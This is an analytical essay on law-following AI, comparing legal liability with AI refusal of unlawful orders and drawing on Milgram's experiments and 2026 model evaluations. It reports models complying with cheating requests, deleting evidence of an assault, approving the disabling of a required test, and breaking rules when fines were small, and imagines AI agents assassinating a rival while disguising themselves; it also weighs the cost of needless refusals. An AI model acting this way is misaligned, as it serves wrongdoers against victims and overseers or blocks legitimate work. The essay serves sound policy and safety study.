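The case for refusal is strongest where liability may not apply. In 2024 the US Supreme Court considered presidential immunity from prosecution in *Trump v. United States*. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, imagined a president who orders Navy commandos to assassinate a political rival. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan point out that even if the president were immune, the commandos would have a legal duty to refuse and could face punishment if they obeyed.

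They then imagine a team of AI agents trained to be loyal to the president. The agents would have no legal duty to refuse and could not be punished. If the president was immune and no other person took part, a court would have nobody to convict. Better detection would not help, because the expected penalty would be zero even if the whole country knew who had given the order.

The hypothetical cannot show how human commandos would behave, and O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan say only that "hopefully" none would obey. But the president would at least have to find people willing to carry out the order, whereas with AI henchmen there would be no one to persuade.

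O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan also worry about less dramatic abuses, such as AI agents at the tax authority that could select the president's opponents for audits without leaving a record of why. They object in principle to officials who treat legal penalties as an acceptable consequence of breaking the law. They note that in constitutional cases the preferred remedy is a court order to stop the violation, which suggests that officials are meant to obey the law, not merely accept penalties for breaking it.

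Their demand is fairly narrow. They would require law-following AI for the government's most coercive domestic work, including surveillance, prosecution, policing and prisons, and would have Congress pay only for agents that have passed a test. They take no firm position on private companies because, much like the defenders of liability, they expect lawsuits and law enforcement to provide a significant safeguard.

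Congress could instead keep AI out of such work altogether. *Law-Following AI* argues that a ban probably would not last, since rival governments might use AI anyway and officials may need trusted AI systems to supervise untrusted ones.

### What developers tell their models to refuse

Some AI companies already tell their models to decline certain orders. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, and *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review, singles out the constitution's treatment of conscientious objection. The constitution compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters and an employee who refuses to break antitrust law. This comparison treats Claude as one of the many participants whose cooperation a seizure of power requires. The constitution tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power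 illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself".

The wording is broader than O'Keefe's proposal in one way. A concentration of power can be illegitimate without being illegal, so Claude might have to refuse an order that a court would allow.

OpenAI relies more on a chain of command. According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company aims to benefit humanity but does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own. The models should follow instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, within limits. The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, contains "red-line principles" against using the models for severe harms such as crimes against humanity. An earlier version required the models to comply with applicable laws, according to *Law-Following AI*.

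OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a new structure built around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimizing harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the red lines unchanged. In explaining the purpose of the highest-ranking rules, the revision puts more emphasis on legal violations and less on preventing physical harm, which Mowshowitz considers a mistake. It also bars models from delegating a task to get around a prohibition, so an AI accountant could not have another AI agent make a forbidden entry.

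Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* is still a draft, released for public consultation on September 14, 2026. It is 37 pages long and should guide the company's own models from 2027, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models, as Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reported. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) adds that models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

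A model that refuses to falsify accounts can still let its principal shut it down, much as Schneeman could refuse to make an entry without stopping WorldCom from dismissing him. The greater weakness is that a principal who controls the model's training could train it to stop refusing and then repeat the order.

The companies can also rewrite these documents at any time. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, object that Anthropic's talk of a constitution risks obscuring who has the power to shape the AI and who is accountable for it. Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution and can amend it, so the document does not bind the company the way a national constitution binds a government. A statute requiring law-following AI would answer part of this criticism by giving courts a standard the developer could not change. How closely the models follow their written rules is a separate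 question that only tests can answer.

### Whose reading of the law governs

*Law-Following AI* argues that the law is a more legitimate source of limits than a developer's own values, because elected representatives make laws and courts settle disputes about what they mean. It cites Google's Gemini image generator, which in early 2024 depicted German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse. Critics attributed the images to the political views of Google's staff. A developer who could point to a statute would be less open to that complaint.

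Someone still has to interpret the statute. If each AI relied on its own judgment, it might reach a conclusion that few lawyers would accept, and thousands of copies might act on it. The article considers having the AI instead predict what a court would decide. The prediction would have to exclude some facts that affect verdicts, because an AI should not treat an act as lawful just because it could bribe the judge, hide the evidence or persuade the president to issue a pardon.

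American federal courts make a similar prediction when they apply state law that the state's courts have left unclear. But some rules that bind the executive branch are unlikely ever to come before a court, so the AI would have little to base a prediction on. Liability would be of little use for those rules either, because nobody would sue.

If AIs follow the courts, individual judges could also gain too much power. One trial judge's ruling might change the behavior of every law-following AI in the country on the same day. The article suggests sending such disputes to panels of judges drawn at random from different districts, so that the outcome depends less on one judge's views.

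The conflict is sharpest inside the executive branch. The president can issue legal interpretations that bind the whole branch, but usually leaves this to the Attorney General and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. Suppose the president ordered a rival killed and that office advised that the killing was lawful. An AI that accepted the advice would carry out the order, while one that relied on its prediction of a court's view would refuse. The president could then argue that Congress had unconstitutionally put an AI's interpretation of the law above the president's.

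O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan believe there are good arguments against this objection, but they do not set them out in their essay. They want the case to be "airtight" because the current Supreme Court has been receptive to broad claims of presidential power.

Congress might reduce the conflict by copying the rule for human soldiers, who must refuse clearly illegal orders but may presume that others are lawful. The AI would accept the executive's interpretation where the law is unclear and refuse only when no reasonable reading could support the order. It would refuse to kill the rival, but the president would keep much more freedom in less obvious cases, such as deciding whom to investigate.

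### Needless refusals and bad laws

Most orders are lawful, so even a low rate of mistaken refusals can be harmful. Suppose an AI official receives 10,000 orders a month, five of them unlawful, and wrongly declines 1% of the rest. It would block about 100 lawful orders to stop at most five unlawful ones. In a tax office, a lawyer could review the blocked orders within a few days, but in a military emergency the delay could lead to deaths.

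The proposal tries to limit this drawback by covering only the most important laws. *Law-Following AI* gives much more weight to murder and violations of the Constitution than to jaywalking, and would let an agent consult human lawyers in hard cases. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan would probably exempt harmless tasks, such as writing leaflets for national parks. These measures would help, although a principal who chose the lawyers could choose ones who always approved. The article also acknowledges that requiring proof that an agent obeys the law before it is used could slow the government's adoption of AI, and calls this perhaps the most significant objection. It expresses optimism that better-designed requirements could address the problem, but leaves the design to later research.

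The case is harder to make when the laws themselves are bad. In an autocracy, an AI that rigorously followed the law might report dissidents to the police because a statute required it. It would also refuse to help them organize an illegal protest, while an AI that put their orders above the law would help. Human officials sometimes ignore cruel laws or enforce them halfheartedly, and replacing those officials with law-following AI would remove that restraint on the government. *Law-Following AI* leaves this problem to future research.

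Anthropic's constitution suggests one possible way to handle an unlawful order that a decree has since made legal. A model that refuses to help concentrate power illegitimately might still refuse to carry it out. But someone must decide which governments and laws are legitimate, and at present that is the developer. A country that did not trust a foreign company with that decision could train its own model without the refusals.

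## The case for using both checks together

*Law-Following AI* presents an AI's refusal to break the law as a complement to legal liability, for use where liability protects people poorly. It gives the speed bump as an example of control by design. A speed bump slows every driver, whereas a fine deters only drivers who think the police might catch them. A town can use both speed bumps and fines.

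### Four considerations

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Shavell (1984) asked when the state should make people pay for harm and when it should regulate their conduct in advance. He thought the choice depended on who knows more about the risk, whether the wrongdoer can pay, whether the wrongdoer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), contains the mathematics. Shavell was writing about accidents, but a law requiring AI members to decline unlawful orders would also be advance regulation.

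Liability often has an advantage over regulation because the people acting know more about the risks than the regulator does. In one of Shavell's examples, a man cutting down a tree in his backyard knows far better than any official whether it might hit his neighbor's garage. A company also knows better than a regulator what work it has given its AI. A duty to refuse avoids part of this problem, because the regulator only has to write the duty, and the AI applies it to each order using the company's records. But like Schneeman at WorldCom, the AI may not know the reasons for the order.

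Damages have less effect on someone who cannot pay them. A hotel fire or dam collapse can cost more than the owner is worth, which Shavell counted in favor of regulation. AI could make this problem more common, since a company with three employees and little money might run thousands of agents. It would matter less for a large bank that automated its accounts department, because the bank could still pay as much as before.

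Wrongdoers may also escape lawsuits because nobody can trace the harm to them. The Lawfare scholars worry that a government AI could hack a rival politician without revealing that it worked for the government. It might also finish before a court could order it to stop. Refusal has the advantage here because it doesn't depend on anyone identifying the culprit.

Liability costs less to administer than regulation, since courts act only after harm occurs, while regulators must check careful companies too. AI may narrow the gap, because one set of tests could cover thousands of copies of the same model, whereas an employer has to vet human recruits one at a time. Much of that saving would disappear if every customer retrained the model and each version needed its own test.

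### When it pays to use both

In Shavell's model, a company chooses how much to spend on care, *x*. Spending more lowers the probability *p(x)* of an accident that would cause harm *h*. Society does best when the company minimizes *x + p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A company that faces only liability instead minimizes *x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*, where *q* is the chance of a lawsuit and *y* is the company's assets. It spends too little on care if it might not be sued or could not pay for all the harm.

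A regulator can require more care but cannot see how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard for all of them. That standard is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous. If companies are also liable for the harm they cause, the regulator can lower the standard, because the threat of lawsuits will lead the more dangerous ones to take more care than it requires.

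Shavell gives an example in which accidents cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. If regulation is the only check, the best standard requires every company to spend about $86 on care. Adding liability lowers the best standard to $70 if each company has $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, and the standard then affects only companies whose accidents would cause less than about $13,000 of harm. If each company has $60,000 in assets and a 50% chance of being sued, the best standard remains $86, and liability adds nothing because it would not lead even the most dangerous company to spend more than the rule requires.

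The model therefore supports using both checks only where liability already works reasonably well. If nobody can sue or prosecute a president, *q* is zero and the duty to refuse is the only check. The model also assumes that companies meet the standard. Shavell thought imperfect enforcement would not essentially change the analysis, which is plausible for accidents but less so for a principal who wants to commit fraud and would also try to get around the standard.

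Where liability does work, it could reduce the number of needless refusals. Suppose the AI official, which blocked about 100 lawful orders a month to stop five unlawful ones, refused only obvious crimes instead. It might block 10 lawful orders and let two unlawful ones through. Courts would have to deal with those two, and they could do so only if someone discovered them.

### Gatekeepers

Governments already use liability to produce refusals. Huang argues in a University of Chicago dissertation that they need to because raising a fine adds no deterrence once the fine exceeds what a person owns, and prisons and investigators are expensive. Governments therefore turn to people already close to the wrongdoer.

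In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) gave that name to private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate. An auditor is the standard example. A company that wants to sell shares to the public needs an auditor to check its accounts, and the auditor can see false figures before any investor loses money. If the law makes auditors liable for helping with a fraud, they have a reason to refuse.

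Kraakman's *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (1998) describes this strategy as a supplement for cases where the company's own liability is too weak. Against deliberate wrongdoing, its success depends largely on how easily the wrongdoer can find someone less honest, as WorldCom's executives did inside their own company.

An AI member is well placed to act as a gatekeeper, but a court cannot hold it liable for cooperating, so the law would have to put pressure on the company that built the model or the one that rents out the computers it runs on. *Law-Following AI* considers technical measures to keep AI henchmen off large-scale computing infrastructure. If only a few companies could supply capable AI, a principal refused by one of them would have few others to ask.

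Some AI suppliers have already lost the power to refuse. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, describes how the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to a mass email. Rozenshtein argues that Meta could not refuse this use because it had made the model freely available. Suppliers that keep control of their models may still not know what customers do with them. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a list of proposals from the research organization Forethought, notes that government contracts often forbid AI companies to retain any data.

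Gatekeepers who fear liability can also refuse too much. Huang reports that banks have withdrawn from Caribbean countries to avoid the risk of serving money launderers, and that such withdrawals cut off innocent customers. An AI developer liable for all its customers' fraud might likewise stop serving small foreign companies whose honesty it could not easily check.

### The proposals applied to one plot

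*Law-Following AI* describes a hypothetical American president in 2032 who secretly orders a military team of AI agents to kill an election opponent. The agents hack the opponent's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge, imitating the coding style of foreign hackers to hide their own identity. The proposed reforms would apply at different points in this plot.

The article proposes that anyone who wants to use AI in high-stakes work should first have to show that the system follows the law. This would restore refusal as a check, since a team of agents that deserved to pass would refuse an unlawful order. The government already screens people for such work. Convicted felons, for example, generally cannot join the FBI or the armed forces. But a test could miss a backdoor, a hidden feature that makes a system behave lawlessly under certain conditions. The Lawfare scholars ask how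 Congress could be confident that a system has none.

*Law-Following AI* also considers nullification rules, which would deny legal force to an AI system's acts unless the system had been shown to follow the law. If a system without that showing issued a tax penalty, for example, the taxpayer would not owe it. Like a successful refusal, this keeps the principal from benefiting from the wrong, although a court might have to confirm that the penalty was void. Nullification would not protect the people on the bus, because a killing does not need legal force to succeed.

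A right to claim damages from the federal government for harm done by its AI would restore liability. The victims' families could use it, but they would first have to learn that the hackers were not foreign. Damages also affect governments less predictably than they affect companies. A company will cut back an activity that costs it too much in damages, but Kraakman points out that nobody knows whether a body outside the market would do too much or too little of the activity.

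Other proposals would replace the human witness with automatic reporting and records. The Lawfare scholars ask whether government AI could comply automatically with congressional subpoenas or send real-time updates to designated committees. Forethought proposes that agencies log their use of AI comprehensively and keep the logs as federal records. It also proposes systems that automatically flag suspicious behavior to a congressional committee or a court like the one that oversees intelligence surveillance. These measures would strengthen liability by supplying evidence, and a warning that arrived early enough could also prevent the harm.

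The Lawfare scholars also ask whether government AI could obey court orders automatically. Judges could then halt an operation already under way, but only if they learned of it in time.

Forethought's ideas for autonomous weapons would leave some people able to refuse. Several people might have to authorize an attack, and the law might limit how much autonomous force one person can command. The president would then have to persuade another person, and the AI would not have to interpret any law.

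Companies may need an extra incentive to keep logs. Kraakman describes a problem, identified by the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen in 1994, that a company that looks for wrongdoing by its staff may create evidence against itself. Suppose a fraud carries a penalty of 100. Without logs, there is a 10% chance of fraud and a 30% chance that investigators detect it, so the company expects to pay 3. Keeping logs cuts the chance of fraud to 6% but doubles the chance of detection to 60%, which raises the expected payment to 3.6. A company that cared only about the penalty would not keep logs, even though they would prevent 40% of frauds.

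Courts could correct this by halving the penalty for companies that keep complete logs, which would lower the expected payment to 1.8. Legislatures could also require the logs and punish companies that don't keep them. Kraakman cites the American sentencing guidelines for corporate crime as an existing system that combines strict liability with a separate incentive to monitor.

### Who would pass these laws

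Forethought shares the worry that such rules could slow the government's adoption of AI, because a democracy also has to survive foreign competition. It therefore prefers safeguards that barely reduce capability. Logging probably reduces it less than requiring several people to approve each use of a weapon, which could cause dangerous delays in a fast-moving attack.

The political obstacles may be greater. Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked at the Justice Department, notes that a president can veto limits on presidential power, and he finds it very hard to imagine Congress overriding the veto. A president could also interpret the law narrowly or use secrecy rules to keep AI systems from scrutiny. Officials meant to review AI decisions might simply approve them all. Rozenshtein adds that both parties want presidential power when they hold the presidency.

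Forethought is more hopeful. Congress has to pass bills for the military and the intelligence agencies every year, and members can add new rules to them. According to Forethought, only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons, and the government could rescind it at any time. Scandals can also prompt new laws. In the 1970s the Church Committee, a Senate inquiry into abuses by intelligence agencies, led to a law on surveillance.

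But someone has to expose the scandal first. The Lawfare scholars note that the My Lai massacre and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq became public because employees and officers spoke up. If AI replaces such people, Congress may never learn of the abuses that would persuade it to act. Automatic reporting is therefore worth enacting early, while there are still people inside the government to reveal what it is doing.

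Companies are easier to bind by law than a president because they can lobby against a bill but cannot veto it. Combining the two checks is therefore most achievable for companies, which liability already partly restrains, and least achievable for the presidency, where both checks are weak.

### When both checks fail together

Two weak checks can add up to a stronger one if they fail for different reasons. Huang imagines 100 wrongdoers and two independent methods of detection, each of which catches half of them. The first catches 50 and the second catches half of the rest, for a total of 75. Refusal and liability could combine in the same way if AI members declined half of all unlawful orders and courts punished half of those that were carried out.

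The total would be lower if the same principals defeated both checks. Suppose half the principals control both their AI's training and its logs. They train away the refusals and erase the evidence, so neither check works against them, while both work perfectly against everyone else. Each check alone would still restrain 50 wrongdoers in 100, but using both would restrain only the same 50.

In the executive branch, a single legal opinion could disable both checks. The Lawfare scholars report that administrations increasingly use opinions from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel to give officials effective immunity for legally doubtful acts. If government AI also had to accept that office's interpretation of the law, one opinion could protect the official who gave an order and also make the AI obey it.

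One check can also weaken the other. In Huang's example, if the police raise their detection rate from 50% to 60%, a second method catches 20 more wrongdoers instead of 25, so potential victims have less reason to pay for it. A company that trusted its AI to refuse might cut its internal audit team for the same reason. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, a law review article on securities fraud, criticizes earlier research for studying lawyers, bankers and accountants one at a time when several work on the same deal and depend on one another.

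A certificate that an AI follows the law could do similar damage. *Compliance Gatekeepers* (2024) argues that corporate insiders use shareholders' money to hire outside compliance experts, who have a reason to go easy on the clients who pay them. The insiders gain plausible deniability, and public enforcers may treat them leniently for having relied on experts. A company could likewise buy a certificate for its accounting AI and show it to the court after a fraud.

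*Compliance Gatekeepers* proposes that wrongdoers should get credit for expert advice only if the experts face a meaningful threat of liability, or at least have to work transparently. Shavell describes a general principle that meeting a regulatory standard does not protect anyone from liability, and courts could also apply this principle to AI.

The logs need similar protection from the principal. If an AI sent its logs to an outside body as it worked, a principal who had trained away the AI's refusals could not erase the evidence afterwards. The principal might block the logs, but the outside body would notice when they stopped arriving.

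## How often people and machines refuse

The case for AI that declines unlawful orders rests partly on the claim that soldiers, officials and accountants refuse such orders often enough to restrain the people who give them. If they rarely refuse, replacing them with obedient AI removes little restraint. Psychologists and historians have studied how people respond when an authority tells them to harm others, and recent experiments have given the same dishonest instructions to people and to AI systems.

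### Milgram's experiments

In 1961 and 1962 the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran what he told participants was a study of learning. An experimenter asked each participant to give a learner increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The shocks were fake, and the learner was an actor who screamed from the next room. In the standard version, 25 of 40 participants continued to the maximum of 450 volts. Psychiatrists who read a description of the experiment had predicted a rate about 500 times lower.

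Milgram ran 23 versions of his obedience experiment. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined the 21 in which obeying meant going to 450 volts. Of the 740 participants in those versions, 43.6% went that far, but the rate varied widely with the circumstances.

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Another person gave the shocks | 37 of 40 |
| Two fellow teachers urged the participant to continue | 29 of 40 |
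| Standard version | 25 of 40 |
| The learner sat in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| The participant held the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| The experimenter left the room | 9 of 40 |
| Two experimenters gave conflicting directions | 4 of 20 |
| The learner was a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Two fellow teachers refused to continue | 4 of 40 |
| The participant chose the voltage | 1 of 40 |

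In the standard version, 15 of 40 people defied the experimenter, but 36 of 40 did so after two fellow teachers, both actors, had refused. A refusal can therefore matter even when a colleague could do the same work, because the colleague may then refuse too. The refusals at WorldCom may have achieved so little partly because Schneeman, DiCicco, Wasserott and Brabbs worked in different parts of the company, where few of the others are likely to have seen them refuse. Vinson stopped making false entries only when she, Normand and Yates agreed to stop together.

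In the version of Milgram's obedience experiment with the most obedience, participants read out the questions while someone else pressed the shock switches, and 37 of 40 continued to the end. This is a bad sign for organizations that keep a few people working alongside AI. An employee who prepares data for an AI accountant is in a similar position, since the AI would make any false entry.

Each version had only 20 or 40 participants, and historians have found troubling differences between Milgram's published account and what happened in his laboratory. But later experiments have also found high obedience. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, repeated the standard version in Poland but stopped at 150 volts to protect participants. Of 40 participants, 36 reached that limit. Among another 40, who had first taught the learner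 the material, 31 reached it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. An American replication in 2009 found compliance slightly below Milgram's, according to *Freedom and Anxiety*. Stopping early leaves open how many would have gone on to 450 volts.

Some psychologists think that many of Milgram's participants obeyed because they dreaded a confrontation. Grzyb and Dolinski cite an analysis of his data in which an average of 55% completed the experiment when stopping meant defying the experimenter face to face, compared with 11% when it did not. If that explanation is right, people should find it easier to refuse a distant manager than one standing beside them. An AI has no such dread, so a developer who wanted it to refuse would face one fewer obstacle.

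Fear of consequences made little difference in another experiment. *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim* describes participants who expected to take the learner's place next and receive shocks for their own mistakes. Nearly all of them obeyed, as did a comparison group who didn't expect this. Each group had only 20 people, and a shock from a fellow participant is very different from a prison sentence. Still, the result fits with how little Vinson had thought about the consequences.

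People refuse more often when each refusal is a smaller step. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* describes a test in which 53 military officer cadets received dozens of separate orders to shock someone. Every cadet refused at least once. Between 62% and 66% spared the other person in at least a tenth of the trials, compared with 71% to 75% of civilians in earlier research. Six cadets did so in more than 90% of trials. Military training may therefore reduce refusal somewhat, but it does not come close to eliminating it.

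### A police battalion with permission to refuse

In July 1942 Major Wilhelm Trapp assembled the men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 at Józefów, in German-occupied Poland. Their orders were to send Jewish men of working age to labor camps and shoot the women, children, elderly and sick. According to the Holocaust Historical Society's *German Police Battalion 101*, Trapp then offered to excuse any of the older men who felt unable to take part. One man stepped forward immediately, and others followed.

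Battalions of this kind had about 500 men. Browning (1991), a historian of the Holocaust, writes that the reserve units were mostly drafted civilians the army considered too old for the front. In a later excerpt from his book about the battalion, *Ordinary Men* (Browning, 2024), he estimates that perhaps 10% of the men, and certainly no more than 20%, did not become killers. He considers explanations for the killing such as racism, careerism, deference to authority and conformity, and finds that each applies to some degree but none without qualification.

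Obedience to orders cannot fully explain why the men took part, because Trapp had given some of them permission to refuse. Those who declined did not save the victims, since hundreds of other men were available.

Refusal at this rate would be a stronger check on a plan that needed particular people. Suppose each person has a 20% chance of refusing and decides independently. If a plan needs five particular people, the chance that all five agree is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so about two in three such plans would fail. If the principal can choose any five people out of 500, the plan will almost certainly go ahead.

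Liability came too late to restrain the battalion. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum notes that just after the war only four members faced legal consequences, for killing 78 Poles in another town. A Polish court sentenced two of them to death and two to prison. Prosecutors in Hamburg did not begin investigating the battalion as a whole until 1962. Fourteen men went on trial in 1967, and five received prison terms of five to eight years, which the courts later reduced.

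### What soldiers say they would do

In June 2025 researchers at the University of Massachusetts surveyed 818 active-duty American troops. About 80% recognized a duty to uphold the Constitution, human rights and humanitarian law even if ordered to violate them (UMass Amherst, 2025). Charli Carpenter and Geraldine Santoso reported in The Conversation that 9% would obey any order.

The survey shows that most troops know the rule, which they must know to follow it, but not that 80% would refuse. A soldier answering a questionnaire has time to think and no officer waiting for a reply, and the psychiatrists' estimate for Milgram's experiment shows how badly people can predict obedience. Conduct under real orders is better evidence, for example that of the South Korean officers involved in the martial law attempt of December 2024.

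Soldiers who refuse orders also take a legal risk. American military courts may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and a soldier who disobeys can be convicted if it was. A soldier who correctly judges that the order is unlawful has a complete defense, but may have to wait for a court-martial to confirm it.

Civilians have more protection. Federal law forbids government agencies from punishing employees who refuse an order that would require them to break a law, rule or regulation. Most private employers in the United States can fire staff without giving a reason, but courts in some states make an exception. In *Sabine Pilot Service v. Hauck* (1985), the Texas Supreme Court let a deckhand sue his employer, who he said had fired him for refusing to pump a boat's bilges illegally into the water. He had to prove that his refusal was the only reason. Congress passed the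 Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, about a month after WorldCom disclosed its false accounts. The act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud, including to a supervisor.

These protections are a form of liability after the fact. They let an employee sue over a lost job, but they do not stop the employer from firing her. Someone in Vinson's position today could still lose her salary and her family's insurance and wait a long time to recover them. Refusing would be less risky than in 2000 but still frightening.

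Since November 2025 American politicians have also fought over whether a senator may remind soldiers that they can refuse illegal orders. Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator and retired Navy captain, did so in a video with five other members of Congress. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened him with a court-martial and later with demotion and the loss of retirement pay, according to Raw Story's *Pete Hegseth sued by Mark Kelly after demotion threat* (2026). Kelly sued in January 2026 to stop Hegseth from acting against him, according to The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Mark Kelly v. Pete Hegseth* (2026).

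The video's message was close to the rule in the Pentagon's manual. But Milgram's participants refused far more often after others had openly refused, so threatening a prominent person who supports refusal could discourage it even if the law stays the same. The Massachusetts survey took place five months before the video, so it cannot measure any such effect.

### The same instructions given to people and to machines

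*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared people and AI directly. Its 13 experiments involved more than 8,000 people, according to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*.

In the first experiment, 597 participants watched ten die rolls in private and earned as many cents per roll as the number reported. About 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest. The others had to leave the reporting to a machine, and they instructed it in one of three ways:

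- Some specified exactly which number the machine should report for each roll. About 75% were honest.
- Some chose the data that would train the machine, taken from an honest player, an occasional cheat or a player who always reported a six. About 50% were honest.
- Some set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". Only about 15% chose honesty.

A second experiment with 801 people made delegation optional. About half chose to delegate, and their honesty fell in almost the same way. The results show that the principal's own reluctance to cheat is a restraint that comes before any member's refusal. People who would not lie themselves, or write down a rule for lying, were willing to turn a dial towards profit. Such a vague goal can also make it harder to prove what the principal intended.

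Köbis and colleagues then asked 390 principals to write instructions in ordinary language and recruited 975 other people to carry them out. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those meant for people and those meant for machines. But when principals asked for as much cheating as possible, people complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 complied 93% of the time, according to the Max Planck Society. The people who refused did so even though they could earn a bonus for complying.

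The researchers also gave the requests for full cheating to four models several times. Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of them, while GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98%.

In another set of experiments, earnings were taxed and the tax went to the Red Cross, so cheating took money from a charity. Compliance with requests for full cheating fell to 26% among people and 61% for GPT-4. In both tasks, replacing a person with the machine more than doubled the chance that the fraud the principal wanted was carried out.

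Adding a prohibition reduced compliance, but the effect depended on its wording and position. Köbis and colleagues tested a general reminder about fairness, a statement that misreporting the die was dishonest, and an outright ban on misreporting it. They placed each message either in the system's standing instructions or at the end of the principal's request. The outright ban at the end of the request worked best, cutting the odds of compliance by more than 99% in the die task and 94% in the tax task. In the tax task, the statement that misreporting was dishonest had no detectable effect when it appeared in the standing instructions.

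This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to make AI law-abiding with one general instruction, because the most effective message had to name the particular wrong, and a principal planning a fraud would be unlikely to include it in the request. The researchers also found that when principals could choose between agents based on past reports, they preferred dishonest ones, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

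The experiments probably overstate how often an employee would refuse. The human agents were strangers working for small sums, with no boss present and no career to protect, while Vinson had far more to lose. The experiments also involved dishonest acts that were not always illegal, and all four models date from 2024 or earlier.

### Models tested in 2026

Tests published in 2026 show much larger differences between models. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) tested 16 models in January, ten times each, on a story about a bank whose chief executive had apparently attacked an employee who was about to report fraud. The executive then told the AI to delete the employee's messages, including a plea for help. Twelve models deleted evidence in at least half of their runs, and four never did. OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 obeyed all ten times, while its newer GPT-5.2 tried to get help all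 ten times. Rivasseau instructed the models to obey the chief executive and protect profits, so this is a reasonable test of whether a model will act as a henchman, but it used only one story and some models may have recognized it as a test.

The leading models of late 2026 are harder to corrupt than the ones Köbis and colleagues tested. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested models in small teams where a colleague pushed for an unsafe shortcut or hid misconduct. Five leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, resisted the shortcut in at least 93% of tests and reported the misconduct in all of them. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, resisted the shortcut in 75%. The requests were unsafe but not always unlawful, and the study had no human comparison group.

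The remaining failures partly resemble Milgram's, in that models sometimes gave way when a colleague had already taken the forbidden step and only wanted approval. Opus 5.5 approved switching off a required software test in 22% of runs when one colleague asked, and in 43% to 48% when four to sixteen colleagues backed the request. It approved in only 8% of runs with fifteen neutral colleagues present, so agreement among the others mattered more than their number. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon never approved the change.

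Opus 5.5 refused every time when switching off a check could hurt someone. Treating those cases differently is sensible for software but worrying for fraud, because a false ledger entry looks much more like a disabled test than an injury. WorldCom's false entries nevertheless helped conceal losses from thousands of investors.

Another AI's example can make a model more or less likely to cheat. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated on a task in 78% of runs when its peer was silent, 45% when the peer was honest and 98% when the peer cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat in any of these conditions. An honest AI might therefore restrain some of its peers, as the two defiant teachers did in Milgram's laboratory, but it would make no difference in a team of models that always refuse or never refuse.

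Business pressure is harder to resist than an openly criminal order. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had 12 models choose a printer toner supplier under an environmental regulation that required a certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. Across several wordings of the rule and sizes of fine, compliance ranged from 43.5% for the worst model to 89.5% for the best.

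Gemini 3 Flash always complied when the instructions stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine. When they added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, its compliance fell to 34%. The certified supplier cost $2,400 more, so the expected fine was less than the cost of obeying. Compliance returned to 100% when the audit was likely and the fine was $7,200. In this test Gemini acted much like an AI henchman. Once a fine was mentioned, the principal's liability restrained it only when the expected penalty was large enough.

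News that regulators had fined another company raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8% to 92%. When the rule was neutrally worded and the fine was small, an urgent request with a deadline reduced every model's compliance to 9% or less. An instruction to follow all laws regardless of what the user asked fully restored compliance in only one of the 12 models, Qwen 3.5 Flash. Ten of the models were open-weight and none was among the strongest of late 2026, but companies often choose such models because they are cheap and easy to adapt.

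Comparisons of people and models give mixed results. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, Powdthavee (2026) asked 1,201 people and seven models to advise investors. People endorsed fraudulent investments 13% to 14% of the time, and the models never did. But the investor was the likely victim, so the adviser could warn them without defying a principal who wanted the fraud. In *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026), people and commercial models chose copyrighted material at similar rates when nobody mentioned copyright. When told to obey copyright law, people chose it less often than any of the models did.

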